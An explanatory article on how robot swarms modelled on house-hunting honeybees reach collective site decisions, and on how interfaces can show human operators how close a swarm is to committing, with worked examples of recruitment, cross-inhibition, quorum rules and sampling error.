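# Showing operators how close a robot swarm is to a decision, and letting them steer it

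## Swarms that choose, and the people who supervise them

A robot swarm is a large group of simple robots that coordinate by local rules. Each robot senses its surroundings and exchanges short messages with nearby robots, and no central computer directs them. Because the swarm has no single point of failure, it keeps working when some robots break down. For that reason, Zakir, Carletti and colleagues (2025), in *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases*, expect uses in constrained or hazardous places, such as inspecting fire-damaged infrastructure. The size threshold for a swarm is a matter of convention; Cody, Roundtree and Adams (2020), in *Human-Collective Collaborative Site Selection*, set it at fifty robots. Papers in this field also use "collective" or "colony" for much the same thing.

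In some swarms, the robots search an area, report back what they found, and influence one another until the group settles on one option and acts on it. No single robot makes the decision, so a supervisor cannot identify it by looking at one robot. The supervisor has to see how far the process has gone and, if the swarm is heading for a poor option, redirect it while that is still possible. Most of the evidence on how well people do this comes from user studies with simulated swarms, published between 2019 and 2024.

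### House-hunting bees

Swarm designers borrow from two kinds of animal group. In flocks of birds and schools of fish, members position themselves relative to their neighbours and the group moves as one. Ants and bees work from a central hub, where each member returns to exchange information. Crandall, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control*, noted that most research on people and swarms had dealt with the flocking kind, and that much less was known about hub-based colonies. Hub-based swarms make the decisions described here, and they are modelled on honeybee colonies looking for a home.

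In late spring or early summer, a strong honey bee colony divides. The queen and about half the workers, up to 10,000 bees in all, leave and cluster on a nearby branch while several hundred scouts search for a hollow tree. *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms* (Seeley, Visscher and Passino, *American Scientist*, 2006) describes how the scouts choose one. A scout that finds a cavity returns to the cluster and performs a waggle dance. The angle of each waggle run gives the cavity's direction, and its duration gives the distance. Her first dance may have 100 or more circuits for a first-rate cavity, but only about a dozen for a mediocre one. Dances with more circuits send more scouts to look. Each newcomer inspects the cavity herself and dances only if she also finds it good, so the number of scouts grows fastest at the best site.

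The process works well, though not perfectly. On Appledore, a nearly treeless island off the coast of Maine, Seeley and colleagues offered swarms five nest boxes that differed only in size, four of 15 litres and one of 40. The bees chose the large box in four of five trials, even though scouts never found it first.

What triggers the move turned out to be a quorum, meaning a level of agreement that makes members stop deliberating and commit. Unanimity is not required. When the researchers offered two identical, excellent boxes, swarms routinely took off while scouts were still dancing strongly for both; preparations for flight began once 15 or more bees were together at one box. The researchers then put five good boxes side by side, which spread the scouts so thinly that a quorum at any one box took longer to form. Take-off came after 442 minutes on average, against 196 minutes with a single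 box. That experiment used only four swarms, but the difference was large, and it matters to anyone who watches a swarm from outside: visible disagreement does not mean that the decision is still open. (Bees do get something of a second chance. Swarms that took to the air with their scouts still divided could not fly off, and seemed to need to settle again and go on deliberating.)

### Four swarms of drones

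Engineers call the bees' task a best-of-n decision, in which a group collectively chooses the highest-valued of n options, which need not be places. The review *How robots in a large group make decisions as a whole?* (2019) describes this abstraction as appealing because a designer who has a strategy for one best-of-n problem can easily re-implement it for another. Zakir and colleagues ran 24 experiments in which 50 Kilobots, small laboratory robots with very little memory and computing power, chose between two floor colours without a human operator. The outcomes closely followed the trends that the researchers' models predicted.

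Research on operators repeatedly uses a larger, simulated example. Cody and colleagues placed four swarms in an area of about 2 square kilometres, with the hubs 600 metres apart in a square. Each swarm had 200 drones, which could search up to 500 metres from their hub. Each swarm chose among four sites around its hub (many papers call them "targets"), at distances of 150, 250 or 350 metres and with values from 0.7 to 1.0. A drone's estimate of a site's value could be off by up to about 10 per cent. Once a swarm had chosen a site, its hub moved there and a new decision began. The simulated drones flew at a constant 60 kilometres an hour for at least an hour, whereas many commercial rotor drones can stay up for only about 25 minutes.

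Each agent (one robot in the swarm) passes through four stages in each decision. At first every agent is uncommitted. It has no preference, and it either searches for sites or waits in the hub. An agent that finds a site, or that another agent recruits to one, is favouring that site. It advertises the site in the hub, flies out to assess it again, and may still drop it. A committed agent has stopped weighing the options. It stays in the hub and gets the agents it meets to support the same site. An executing agent moves to the chosen site. After arriving, the agents become uncommitted again for the next decision. Other models divide the process into more stages, such as the simulated robots of Crandall and colleagues, which follow the bees more literally and explore, observe, rest, assess and dance.

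Support for a site is the share of the swarm's agents that currently favour it. As support grows, agents begin to detect a quorum from the messages they receive, and the swarm moves from deliberation to commitment. Another threshold that matters to the operator is lock-in, the point after which the available commands can no longer change the swarm's choice. Lock-in depends on the commands as much as on the robots. In the interface of Cody and colleagues, for example, the command to abandon a site turns favouring agents back into uncommitted ones, so it affects fewer agents as more of them commit. Adding a command that recalled committed agents would delay lock-in without changing how the swarm decides.

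An unsupervised swarm can commit to the wrong site, usually because of distance. Agents find nearer sites sooner and can assess them more often, so support for those sites builds earlier regardless of their value. This advantage is called environmental bias. In the simulations, a decision is easy when the best site is the nearest to the hub and hard when it is the farthest away.

### Why a person is there, and how a person can do harm

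Crandall and colleagues give a human operator three roles. The first is to keep the swarm's choice in line with the mission, because objectives shift as a larger plan changes and robots that follow local rules have no representation of that plan. The second is to supply information that the robots cannot sense. For example, the operator may learn that the area around the hub will soon come under threat. The swarm then has to move, but its robots cannot detect anything that would make them avoid an otherwise good site inside the danger zone. The third is to help when the swarm is badly tuned for its surroundings or has lost too many members to assess them accurately.

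Their own tests showed the need to correct bad tuning. They ran a swarm of 100 simulated robots, without human input, 30 times in each of ten environments. In eight environments, between 58 and 99.5 per cent of the robots committed to the best site, and most of the others got lost in traps. In the other two, only 9 and 3 per cent committed to the best site, while about 70 per cent settled for a worse one. Both environments had an adequate site close to the hub and better ones farther out, near traps and obstacles.

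Other researchers give slightly different lists. Kolling's slides, *Human-Swarm Interaction*, add debugging. Barca's *A review of human swarm interaction* adds that a person can take responsibility for decisions when a swarm undertakes high-risk tasks, which is a reason for human supervision even when the swarm would choose well on its own.

How much a person improves the choice depends on how good the swarm already is. Cody and colleagues compared swarms on their own with the same swarms under 28 operators, most of them aged 18 to 30 and recruited on and around a university campus. With the original model, a decision process taken from earlier work on honeybees, the swarms alone picked the best site in about 7 per cent of hard decisions; with an operator, they did so in 56 per cent. With a bias-reducing model, which partly offsets the disadvantage of distant sites, the figure rose from 64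 to 81 per cent. The operators knew nothing about the sites beyond the values the drones reported, but they saw those values side by side on one map, while each drone held an opinion about a single site. The gain is therefore mainly evidence that operators can compensate for a badly tuned swarm. In the version of the task described in *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020), operators also had to keep two swarms from moving to the same site. The mission did not change midway in either task.

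A swarm survives the loss of any member, but giving one person full authority over it adds a single point of failure, as Crandall and colleagues put it. That person may have wrong or partial information, and cannot attend to everything at once in a complicated mission. In the example of the threatened hub, if the operator's signal to move in a certain direction is too strong, the robots search only there and settle on a poor site. If it is too weak, they may pick the attractive site inside the danger zone.

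User studies with swarms that move and search have found that human control can lower performance. In a foraging experiment with 32 participants, which Kolling summarises, a simple autonomous swarm outscored the human operators in open terrain, although the operators adapted well to more complex maps. Roundtree and colleagues cite another study in which operators were necessary in environments full of obstacles and narrow passages, but performance fell when they controlled the swarm so much that its own algorithm could not take effect. These tasks did not involve a best-of-n decision, so they show that too much control can hurt performance, but not how much it hurts a swarm choosing a site. Operators can also intervene too early. Sycara (2016) uses the term neglect benevolence for the observation that a swarm may do better if the operator delays input.

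### What the operator has to know

Whether an operator helps or harms depends partly on how well they understand the situation. Human-factors researchers call this understanding situation awareness. The standard account, which the engineer Mica Endsley published in 1995, divides it into three levels: perceiving what is happening, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Each level depends on the one before, so a person who misreads the present will project badly.

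An interface can support or fail to support each level of situation awareness, which is a state of the operator's knowledge. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a U.S. Army Research Laboratory report, sets out three matching levels of agent transparency, a quality of the interface. "Agent" here means the whole machine that a person supervises, whereas swarm researchers use the word for one robot. Crandall and colleagues adapted the transparency levels to swarms, and Cody and colleagues tested their operators' awareness at each level by asking questions during the task.

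| Level | What the operator knows | What a transparent interface conveys | A question from the tests, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is happening | The state of the swarm and the mission, and what the robots are trying to achieve | Which swarm is investigating site 1? |
| 2 | What it means | Why the robots act as they do | Which site is the best choice for swarm III? |
| 3 | What will happen next | What to expect, and whether the mission will succeed | Which swarm will decide next? |

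The columns fit together less neatly at level 2 than elsewhere. An operator can identify the best site for swarm III by comparing values on the map without knowing why its agents increasingly support a different one. Chen and colleagues add that an interface need not show every level, since the proposed action and projected outcome may be enough when time is short. More transparency should not always increase trust, because an operator who can see that a system is unreliable ought to trust it less. Crandall and colleagues think communication limits make it unlikely that an interface could convey all three levels for every robot, but they expect such information about the swarm as a whole to be useful.

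In the tests, operators answered more than 85 per cent of the questions correctly and did worst on those about the future. Each operator got only three such questions per trial, so the size of the gap is uncertain. It matters, though, because operators need to project what will happen in order to intervene in time.

Chen and colleagues classify errors by whether the machine is right and whether the operator goes along with it. With a swarm, an operator can override a choice that was heading for the best site, or let the swarm continue towards a poor one. Reducing either error makes the other more likely, unless the operator can tell the two cases apart. Operators had little time to do this in the trials of Cody and colleagues. A decision took two to six minutes on average, depending on the decision process and the difficulty, and each operator had to complete twelve decisions in twenty minutes,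 with four swarms deliberating at once. For each swarm, the operator has to judge how close it is to a choice and whether to step in now.

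## How support builds up until the choice is fixed

When support for a site is rising, the operator has to judge whether it will keep rising. In the main user studies, support rises when agents discover the site or its supporters recruit them. It falls when supporters abandon the site on their own or when supporters of a rival site make them abandon it, which is called cross-inhibition.

These rules come from research on bees. Seeley and colleagues (2012) published experiments on the signals honeybee scouts use to stop one another's dances. *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making* (Pais, Hogan and colleagues, 2013) worked out mathematically how those signals affect a swarm's choice. *A Design Pattern for Decentralised Decision Making* (Reina, Valentini and colleagues, 2015) then turned the bee model into instructions for individual robots. Cody and colleagues adopted these instructions,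 with some changes, as their original model.

### From discovery to abandonment

At the start of a decision, most agents are outside the hub, wandering at random. The chance that a wandering agent discovers a site and starts to support it rises with the site's value and falls with its distance from the hub. Cody and colleagues fitted the effect of distance to fifty simulations. Their constants give workable probabilities only if distance is measured in hundreds of metres. On that reading, an agent is about four times as likely to find a site 150 metres away as an equally good one 350 metres away.

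An agent that supports a site travels back and forth between the site and the hub, and it can exchange messages only in the hub. In Reina and colleagues' design, the probability of leaving the hub is nine times the probability of returning, so only about a tenth of the swarm is in the hub at any moment. Cody and colleagues kept that ratio for the average trip.

A supporter may also abandon its site, with a probability equal to a constant divided by the site's value. Agents therefore drop a site worth 0.7 about 43 per cent more often than a site worth 1.0, so bad sites lose support even without opposition from other agents.

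In the hub, an uncommitted agent may meet a supporter and adopt its site. The recruit flies out to assess the site before advertising it, as a honeybee recruit does. A supporter may instead meet an agent that favours a different site, and cross-inhibition may then turn it back into an uncommitted agent, which goes out exploring again. It does not adopt the other agent's site on the spot. In the original model, the probabilities for an agent in the hub are

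$$P_{\text{recruit to } i} = \frac{v_i N_i}{N}, \qquad P_{\text{give up } i} = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{v_j N_j}{N},$$

where $v_i$ is the value of site $i$, $N_i$ the number of agents that support it and $N$ the size of the swarm. Both probabilities multiply value by numbers. A site gains support faster if it is better, but also if it already has more supporters, and a large enough following for a poor site outweighs a small one for a good site.

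According to *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*, a scout bee goes back to being uncommitted after several stop signals, whereas one encounter can be enough for a simulated drone. Biologists have disagreed about what ends the dissent in a real swarm. An older explanation is that each scout dances less and less for her site until she stops, without any pressure from the others. Reina, Marshall and colleagues (2016) argue in *Model of the best-of-N nest-site selection process in honeybees* that the discovery of stop signals means this explanation must be re-examined, since a scout who meets more and more opponents would also dance less over time. The robot model includes both effects, as abandonment and cross-inhibition.

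### Deadlock between similar sites

Two equally good sites ought to be an easy problem, since either will do, but they can leave a swarm stuck with its support evenly split. The bee models describe how this happens with one equation for each site:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_u\left(\gamma_i + \rho_i x_i\right) - x_i\Big(\alpha_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \beta_{ji} x_j\Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the share of scouts supporting site $i$ and $x_u$ the uncommitted share. Uncommitted scouts take up the site through discovery (at rate $\gamma_i$) or recruitment ($\rho_i$). Supporters leave it through abandonment ($\alpha_i$) or cross-inhibition, where $\beta_{ji}$ is the rate at which supporters of site $j$ stop supporters of site $i$. (The bee papers call every supporter "committed", even though she can still change her mind.)

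Suppose that there are two sites with identical rates. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the growth of the lead:

$$\frac{d(x_1 - x_2)}{dt} = (\rho x_u - \alpha)(x_1 - x_2)$$

The cross-inhibition term cancels because cross-inhibition removes equal numbers from both camps. A small lead grows only while $\rho x_u$ is larger than $\alpha$, which requires enough scouts to remain uncommitted. Without cross-inhibition, recruitment drains the uncommitted pool until that condition fails, and any lead then disappears. Cross-inhibition keeps refilling the pool. The larger camp has more recruiters, so it gains more than half of the scouts who pass through the pool, and its lead grows until the other camp has almost gone.

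How much cross-inhibition this takes depends on how good the sites are. Pais and colleagues assumed that discovery and recruitment are proportional to a site's value $v$ and abandonment inversely proportional to it. Cross-inhibition then has to exceed $4v^3/(v^2-1)^2$ to break the deadlock. For two sites of value 2 the threshold is about 3.6, and for two sites of value 5 it is about 0.9. (Values in this formula have to be above 1, so it does not apply directly to the drones' scale, which stops at 1.0.)

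At a given strength of cross-inhibition, a swarm therefore picks quickly and at random between two good sites but stays undecided between two poor ones. This indecision can be useful. In a simulation by Pais and colleagues, a swarm stayed deadlocked between two poor sites until its scouts discovered a better one, which it then chose. An operator should not assume that a stalled swarm has malfunctioned. If no better site turns up, the swarm can still break the deadlock by slowly raising its cross-inhibition until one of the poor sites wins, but stronger cross-inhibition also makes it worse at telling apart two sites of slightly different value.

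Reina and colleagues showed in 2016 that, with the rates of the 2013 model, cross-inhibition cannot break a deadlock among three equally good sites, however strong it is. They had recruitment and cross-inhibition increase together and studied the ratio of this signalling to independent discovery and abandonment. For three sites of value 5, a ratio of 1 left the swarm in deadlock, a ratio of 3 could end in deadlock or in a choice, and a ratio of 10 always produced a choice. The ratio needed to rule out deadlock grows with the square of the number of sites.

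Heavy signalling can lead a swarm to a worse site when the sites differ in value. In the same model with one site of value 5 and two sites that were 10 per cent worse, a swarm with a low ratio always favoured the best site, but less than half of the swarm supported it, perhaps too few for a quorum. Above a ratio of about 2.1, a swarm starting with no supporters could end up at one of the worse sites by chance. The researchers suggest starting with little signalling and increasing it during the decision. The drones' original model ties recruitment and cross-inhibition to value in the same way, but its rules stay constant throughout a decision.

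### Why near sites win

For example, a swarm of 200 agents might be partway through a hard decision. Sixty favour a poor site with a value of 0.7, 150 metres from the hub. Thirty favour the best site, with a value of 1.0, 350 metres away, and the other 110 are uncommitted. Under the original rule, an uncommitted agent in the hub joins the poor site with probability 0.7 × 60/200 = 0.21 and the best site with probability 1.0 × 30/200 = 0.15, so the poor site, which already has more support, attracts more of the new recruits.

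A poor site with an early lead can still lose. Each supporter of the best site recruits more effectively than each supporter of the poor one, so support for the best site can grow faster in proportion and eventually overtake. This happened in the 2015 simulations of Reina and colleagues, in which 500 agents chose a target worth 1.0 at a distance of 2.5 metres over one worth 0.7 at 1.5 metres. Distance tipped the choice towards the nearer target only when the two were equally good, mainly because agents discovered the nearer one sooner.

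The drones did much worse, probably in part because the rules changed. In the 2015 design, every agent had the same probability of returning to the hub, whichever site it supported, so travel time hardly mattered. In Cody and colleagues' implementation of the original model, the probability is one divided by the round-trip time to the site the agent supports. At 60 kilometres an hour, that trip takes 18 seconds for the near site and 42 seconds for the far one.

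By a rough calculation, if the average round trip takes 30 seconds, supporters of the near, poor site spend about 16 per cent of their time in the hub, and supporters of the far, best site about 7 per cent. Only agents in the hub can recruit, so a supporter of the poor site recruits about one and a half times as much as a supporter of the best one, even after allowing for the poor site's lower value. Support for the best site starts later and grows more slowly. The two sets of simulations also differed in that the drones had four sites to choose from and stopped deliberating once they detected a quorum.

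The bias-reducing model adds two corrections. One makes supporters of near sites wait in the hub before recruiting, both after they discover a site and after each later trip to it. Other agents can still inhibit them while they wait. The average wait after a trip is the longest possible round-trip time minus the agent's own, all divided by the value of its site. If the longest trip is to the edge of the 500-metre search range and back, which takes 60 seconds, a supporter of the poor site in the example waits 60 seconds on average and a supporter of the best site waits 18. The trip and wait together then take an average of 78 seconds for the poor site and 60 for the best one.

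The other correction makes supporters of distant sites signal more often. It multiplies their recruitment and cross-inhibition by the site's distance divided by the minimum site distance, here 150 metres. The figure for the poor site stays at 0.21, while the figure for the best site rises to 0.15 × 350/150 = 0.35. The best site now attracts more of the new recruits, even though it has half as many supporters.

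| In the example | Poor site, 150 m | Best site, 350 m |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters out of 200 | 60 | 30 |
| Value | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Recruitment probability, original model | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Distance multiplier | 1.00 | 2.33 |
| Recruitment probability, bias-reducing model | 0.21 | 0.35 |

The multiplier depends only on distance, so it would help a bad site at 350 metres as much as a good one. If the bad site were worth 0.7, each of its supporters would have a weight of 1.63 in recruitment, against 1.0 for a supporter of the best site at 150 metres. The waiting times and the slower discovery of distant sites partly counteract this. The corrections also require the agents to have the minimum and maximum site distances in advance, which may be difficult in an unmapped area.

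### How an agent detects a quorum

The bee equations define a quorum as a fraction of the whole population, such as 80 per cent. A programmer can calculate this fraction from outside the simulation, but an agent can't because it receives messages only from nearby agents. The drones therefore use a local rule that follows an earlier robot model by Parker and Zhang.

Each agent keeps a queue of the last 15 messages it has received. It detects a quorum when all 15 come from agents that are in the same stage as itself and support the same site. The agent empties its queue whenever it changes state. Since the model treats being in the hub and being away from it as different states, all 15 messages have to arrive during a single stay in the hub. In the bias-reducing model, supporters of distant sites send these messages more often, in line with the distance multiplier.

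The rule is very sensitive to the level of agreement because it requires an unbroken run. If each message were an independent draw from the supporters in the hub, the chance that 15 in a row named the leading site would be as follows.

| Share of messages naming the leading site | Chance that 15 in a row name it |
|---|---|
| 67 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 3.5 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 21 per cent |
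| 95 per cent | 46 per cent |

In the example above, the poor site has two thirds of all supporters, and an agent would see a full run about once in 440 attempts. If the site had 90 per cent of supporters, an agent would see one about once in five attempts. A swarm can therefore go from long deliberation to commitment after a fairly small change in support, and the exact moment depends on which agents happen to meet. Messages in a real hub are not independent, because neighbours linger and supporters of near sites are present more often. The second effect can push a near site's share of messages well above its share of supporters.

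A favouring agent commits once it detects a quorum, and commitment then spreads quickly. In the user study, a command that committed two of a swarm's 200 drones was enough to send the rest to the chosen site. When committed agents detect by the same 15-message rule that others have also committed, they begin preparing to leave. A preparing agent sets off after another full run of messages, or after 15 message intervals without receiving any, so a few missing messages do not stop it from leaving. At the new site, the agents use the rule once more before the next decision begins.

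Under the published rules, a committed agent cannot drop its site and return to deliberation. Agents that still favour another site keep their opinion only until they meet a committed agent, so the drones' choice, like the bees', can be fixed while some of the swarm still disagrees.

### What the swarms chose on their own

Cody and colleagues first tested both models without operators. They randomly generated 28 trials and ran each one ten times with each model. They counted a decision as correct if the swarm moved to the highest-valued site within its range, and they measured the time until the swarm arrived there.

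| Simulations without an operator | Original model | Bias-reducing model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy decisions correct | 70.5% | 76.7% |
| Hard decisions correct | 6.8% | 64.0% |
| All decisions correct | 52.1% | 74.6% |
| Mean time, easy decisions | 2.18 min | 4.17 min |
| Mean time, hard decisions | 3.20 min | 5.77 min |
| Mean time, all decisions | 2.46 min | 4.79 min |

The paper describes the bias-reducing model as 57 per cent more accurate in hard decisions. That figure is a difference in percentage points, and the model was right more than nine times as often. The extra weight it gives to distant sites did not reduce its accuracy in easy decisions, so the model does not seem to have overcorrected at the distances in these trials. The results give little evidence about other layouts.

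In hard decisions, the original model's swarms quickly chose a poor site nearby even after agents had discovered the best one, because support for the nearby site was already growing too fast for a site discovered later to catch up. Failure to find the best site therefore does not explain the model's errors. Hard decisions that took longer were more often correct (correlation 0.44), while easy decisions that took longer were more often wrong (−0.37). Both patterns make sense if the nearest site usually wins quickly and decisions are slow when a more distant site has time to compete.

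The bias-reducing model is more accurate but slower. Its decisions took almost twice as long on average, and even easy ones took about two minutes longer. Most of the extra time is deliberation, since the drones need only 9 seconds to fly 150 metres and 21 seconds to fly 350. An operator's commands can therefore affect the decision for longer, but the swarm is also slower in cases where it would have chosen well anyway.

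### Decisive and wrong

In a 2025 preprint, Zakir and colleagues studied cross-inhibition when the worse option is easier to find. They compared it with a simpler rule called direct switching, in which a robot copies the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour. Robots in their experiments occasionally ignored their neighbours and adopted the option they sensed for themselves, which was the colour of the floor beneath them. If the worse option covers more of the floor, robots come across it more often, much as drones come across a poor site near the hub. Zakir and colleagues also showed that stubborn robots and tampered messages lead to the same equations, so the results are relevant to swarms with faulty members or under attack.

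With direct switching, when the worse option had 92 per cent of the better one's quality, a stable majority for the better option formed only if robots ignored their neighbours in at most 5 per cent of updates. Above that limit the swarm stayed split, even though the better option was also the more common one. With cross-inhibition, a clear majority formed even when robots ignored their neighbours in up to about 40 per cent of updates, provided that a robot became uncommitted when its own observation contradicted its opinion. If the robot instead switched straight to the option it had sensed, the limit was about 17 per cent.

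That majority was sometimes for the worse option. Under cross-inhibition a swarm can have two stable outcomes, and its starting state or a few chance encounters can lead it to the wrong one. The two rules' failures would therefore look quite different to a supervisor. A direct-switching swarm in trouble visibly wavers between options, whereas a cross-inhibiting swarm converges as firmly on the worse option as on the better one, so strong agreement is poor evidence that a swarm has chosen well.

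The preprint also suggests that robots should not always rely on each other as much as possible. When the better option was also the more common one, a moderate amount of independent sensing made cross-inhibition more accurate, because the wrong outcome stopped being stable. Too much independent sensing weakened the majority. With three or five options, cross-inhibition deadlocked at a lower rate of independent sensing than it did with two.

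These robots had no hub and no sites to fly to, so the experiments cover the effect of easier discovery but not of travel time, which seems to have hurt the drones' performance. The results do support using large swarms, since in simulations 200 robots using cross-inhibition settled on the worse option less often than 50 did and took about as long to decide.

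## Measuring how far the swarm has converged

A programmer running a simulation can count every supporter of every site at any moment, but an operator would have much less information. In the simulations of Cody and colleagues, drones exchange messages over at most 30 metres and only inside the hub. The interface also communicates only with the hub, because its designers did not want to assume a link to every drone. Agents exploring or assessing a site are out of contact until they come back, so the operator sees estimates based on the agents that have returned.

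Operators can perform well without seeing individual robots if they have a good summary of the swarm. In *Human Influence of Robotic Swarms with Bandwidth and Localization Issues*, Nunnally, Walker and colleagues (2012) gave operators of a foraging swarm three levels of bandwidth. Operators did poorly at the lowest level but well at the highest and at the middle level, where the system compressed the robots' data into a summary of the swarm.

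### What the hub can count

Agents in the hub can report their stage and the site they favour, which gives a count of agents per stage and of supporters per site. The hub can also record the direction in which each agent leaves and returns. Supporters also report the value they measured at their site, but each measurement can be off by about 10 per cent. One agent may therefore report 0.99 for a site whose true value is 0.9, while another reports 0.9 for a site whose true value is 1.0. Averaging many reports removes most of this error, but there are few reports early in a decision, and the interface of Cody and colleagues starts to show a site's value when only two supporters have returned from it.

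Robots that never return also distort the counts. In one environment that Crandall and colleagues simulated, about 60 per cent of the robots committed to the best site and the rest got lost in traps. An interface that divided by the original number of robots would never show more than about 60 per cent support, even though every surviving robot agreed. Dividing by the number of robots heard from recently would avoid this.

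The most important news, that a site has a quorum, may also reach the hub late. In the same simulation, robots detect a quorum as bees do, by counting the others at the site. The hub gets its first sign of the quorum when those robots have flown back and begun to signal that it is time to leave.

### Five measures for one swarm

*Human collective visualization transparency* (2020) includes in its interface requirements that the operator should be able to estimate the swarm's decision process. There are several ways to quantify that process. Suppose that in a swarm of 200 agents, 90 support site A, 50 support site B, 20 support site C and 40 support no site. No agent has committed to a site yet. Half a minute ago, site A had 72 supporters.

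| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share behind the leading site | 90 / 200 | 45% |
| Margin over the runner-up | 45% − 25% | 20 points |
| Share committed | 0 / 200 | 0% |
| Spread of opinion (entropy) | see below | 1.37 bits |
| Predicted time to quorum, if a quorum is 80% of the swarm | 36% to 45% in 30 seconds, extended to 80% | 77 to 117 seconds |

Entropy measures how evenly opinion is spread. Its formula is

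$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is site $i$'s share of all supporters. Here the shares are 0.56, 0.31 and 0.13. Entropy is 0 when all supporters favour the same site and 1.58 bits when they split evenly among three sites, so a value of 1.37 indicates a swarm that is still quite divided. The weakness of this measure is that it ignores uncommitted agents. If only two agents have found a site and both support the same one, entropy is 0, although 99 per cent of the swarm has no opinion. Counting "uncommitted" as another option does not solve the problem, since entropy would then be 0 at the start of the decision as well as at the end.

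The share committed has the opposite fault. It stays at zero for most of the decision and then jumps, so it is a good alarm but a poor measure of progress. If two supporters of site A now committed, the other measures would hardly change, but the choice would probably be settled, because in the user study two committed drones were enough to take a whole swarm to a site.

A predicted time is the most useful number for an operator deciding whether to wait, but the prediction depends on how support grows. If site A keeps gaining 9 percentage points every half minute, it reaches 80 per cent in 117 seconds. If its support keeps growing by a quarter every half minute, as it might while new supporters recruit others, it takes 77 seconds. The estimate is even rougher for the drones, because their quorum rule, a run of 15 matching messages, doesn't correspond to a fixed level of support.

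### When the measures disagree

The interface of Cody and colleagues uses the share of robots supporting the leading site, and treats a share above 30 per cent as a sign that the swarm is about to commit. Two or even three sites can pass 30 per cent at once, and the leading site's share alone cannot distinguish the following two swarms.

| | 45% against 40% | 45% against 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Share behind the leading site | 45% | 45% |
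| Margin over the runner-up | 5 points | 40 points |
| Uncommitted agents | 15% | 50% |
| Entropy among supporters | 1.00 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Chance that 15 independent messages all name the leader | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 5 |

In the swarm with the narrow lead, two large camps keep inhibiting each other, so it may stay undecided for a long time, or the runner-up may overtake. The other swarm has almost no opposition to the leader and plenty of agents left to recruit, so it may commit within moments. The share of agents that have formed an opinion would mislead an operator, since it is 85 per cent in the swarm that is nearly stuck and 50 per cent in the one that is nearly finished. Of the measures that an interface can compute directly from a count, the margin separates these two cases most clearly. It still needs the leader's share beside it, because a leader with 5 per cent and no opposition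 at the start of a decision has a margin of only five points.

Colombo, Eyrea Irazú and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Role of Uninformed Participants in Collective Decision Making*, also used two numbers in their model of a moving group whose informed members pull in two different directions. One number measures how well the members' headings align, and the other measures how far the group leans towards one of the two options. When alignment is strong, the group has decided if it leans towards one option and is heading between them if it does not. A hub-based swarm cannot compromise by moving to a point between two sites, but another result from the model may apply more widely. When two tight clusters had only a sparse link between them, the tension across that link could be a better sign of an approaching split than the average lean of the whole group.

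None of these measures shows whether the leading site is the best one. Jain, Dwivedi and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Prediction of Hub-Based Swarms*, tried to estimate this from the state of the whole swarm. They simulated ten agents choosing between a site of quality 1 and one of quality 0.5, and 348 of 500 runs ended at the better site. For each combination of agent states, they calculated the share of runs passing through it that ended at the better site. Combinations with similar success rates tended to cluster together. They then trained a neural network on swarms of five or ten agents with two to four sites. States from successful runs again tended to lie close together, though the researchers call this judgement subjective.

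This approach needs the state of every agent, including those outside the hub, so an interface limited to the hub could not use it unchanged. The number of possible combinations also grows very quickly with the size of the swarm. There is reason to be careful with predicted times as well. In simulations with two sites, swarms took longer to converge when the sites were farther away and when both sites were similarly poor. A forecast based only on how fast support is rising would leave out both effects.

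### How much a small sample can tell

Suppose that 40 agents have just returned and 24 of them favour the same site. The estimate of support is 60 per cent, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{40}} \approx 0.077$$

The usual 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 15 points, so the site's true support could plausibly be anywhere from 45 to 75 per cent. (In a swarm of 200 the margin is nearer 14 points, because the sample covers a fifth of the swarm.)

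The lead over the runner-up is harder to estimate. If 12 of the other 16 agents favour a second site, the leader is 30 points ahead, with a margin of error of about 28 points. The margin is this wide because a sample that happens to include too many supporters of one site tends to include too few of the other. When two independent samples of 40 are taken at different times, a difference of less than about 21 points between them could be chance. Samples of this size therefore could not distinguish the rise from 36 to 45 per cent that produced the predicted time above from chance.

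In the original model, only about a tenth of the drones, 20 out of 200, are in the hub at any moment. A single head count therefore has a margin of error of about 21 points when support is 60 per cent. Reducing that to 5 points would take reports from about 130 drones. These figures are optimistic because they are calculated as if the drones in the hub were independent draws from the swarm, when they have been recruiting one another.

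Small samples work better when the swarm has only a few, very different states. In *Limited Bandwidth Recognition of Collective Behaviors in Bio-Inspired Swarms*, Brown and Goodrich (2014) simulated 100 agents that would settle into either a flock or a rotating ring. They tried to tell which it would be from the turning rates and neighbour counts of at most ten agents. Accuracy was very high once the pattern had formed, but extremely poor five seconds into a run, because the agents often formed something like a flock first and then flipped into a ring. They had chosen settings at which both outcomes were about equally likely, to make the swarm as easy as possible to switch, and they point out that this also makes its state harder to estimate. Choosing a site is a different task, but an operator faces a similar difficulty there, because the evidence about where the swarm is heading is weakest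 early in a decision, when a command can still have the most effect.

### Why near sites look more popular

Supporters of near sites visit the hub more often, and a larger sample does not correct for this. In the original model, by the rough calculation given earlier, supporters of a site 150 metres away are in the hub about 16 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for supporters of a site 350 metres away.

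Suppose that 80 agents support the far, best site and 50 support the near, poor one. A typical head count in the hub would find about six supporters of the far site and eight of the near one. The near site would seem to lead by 57 to 43 per cent, although the far site is ahead by 62 to 38 in the whole swarm. An operator who believed the count might intervene to help the far site when it was already winning.

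The interface could correct the count by weighting each report, so that each far-site supporter in the hub counted as about 14 agents and each near-site supporter as about six. This would make the estimate noisier, though, because one chance arrival from the far site would add 14 supporters. The interface could instead count every agent seen during the past minute, using identity numbers to avoid counting any agent twice. On the same assumptions, this count would miss about 22 per cent of the far site's supporters and 3 per cent of the near site's. It would correctly show the far site in the lead, with 56 per cent. However, some of the reports would be a minute old, and the decisions last only a few minutes.

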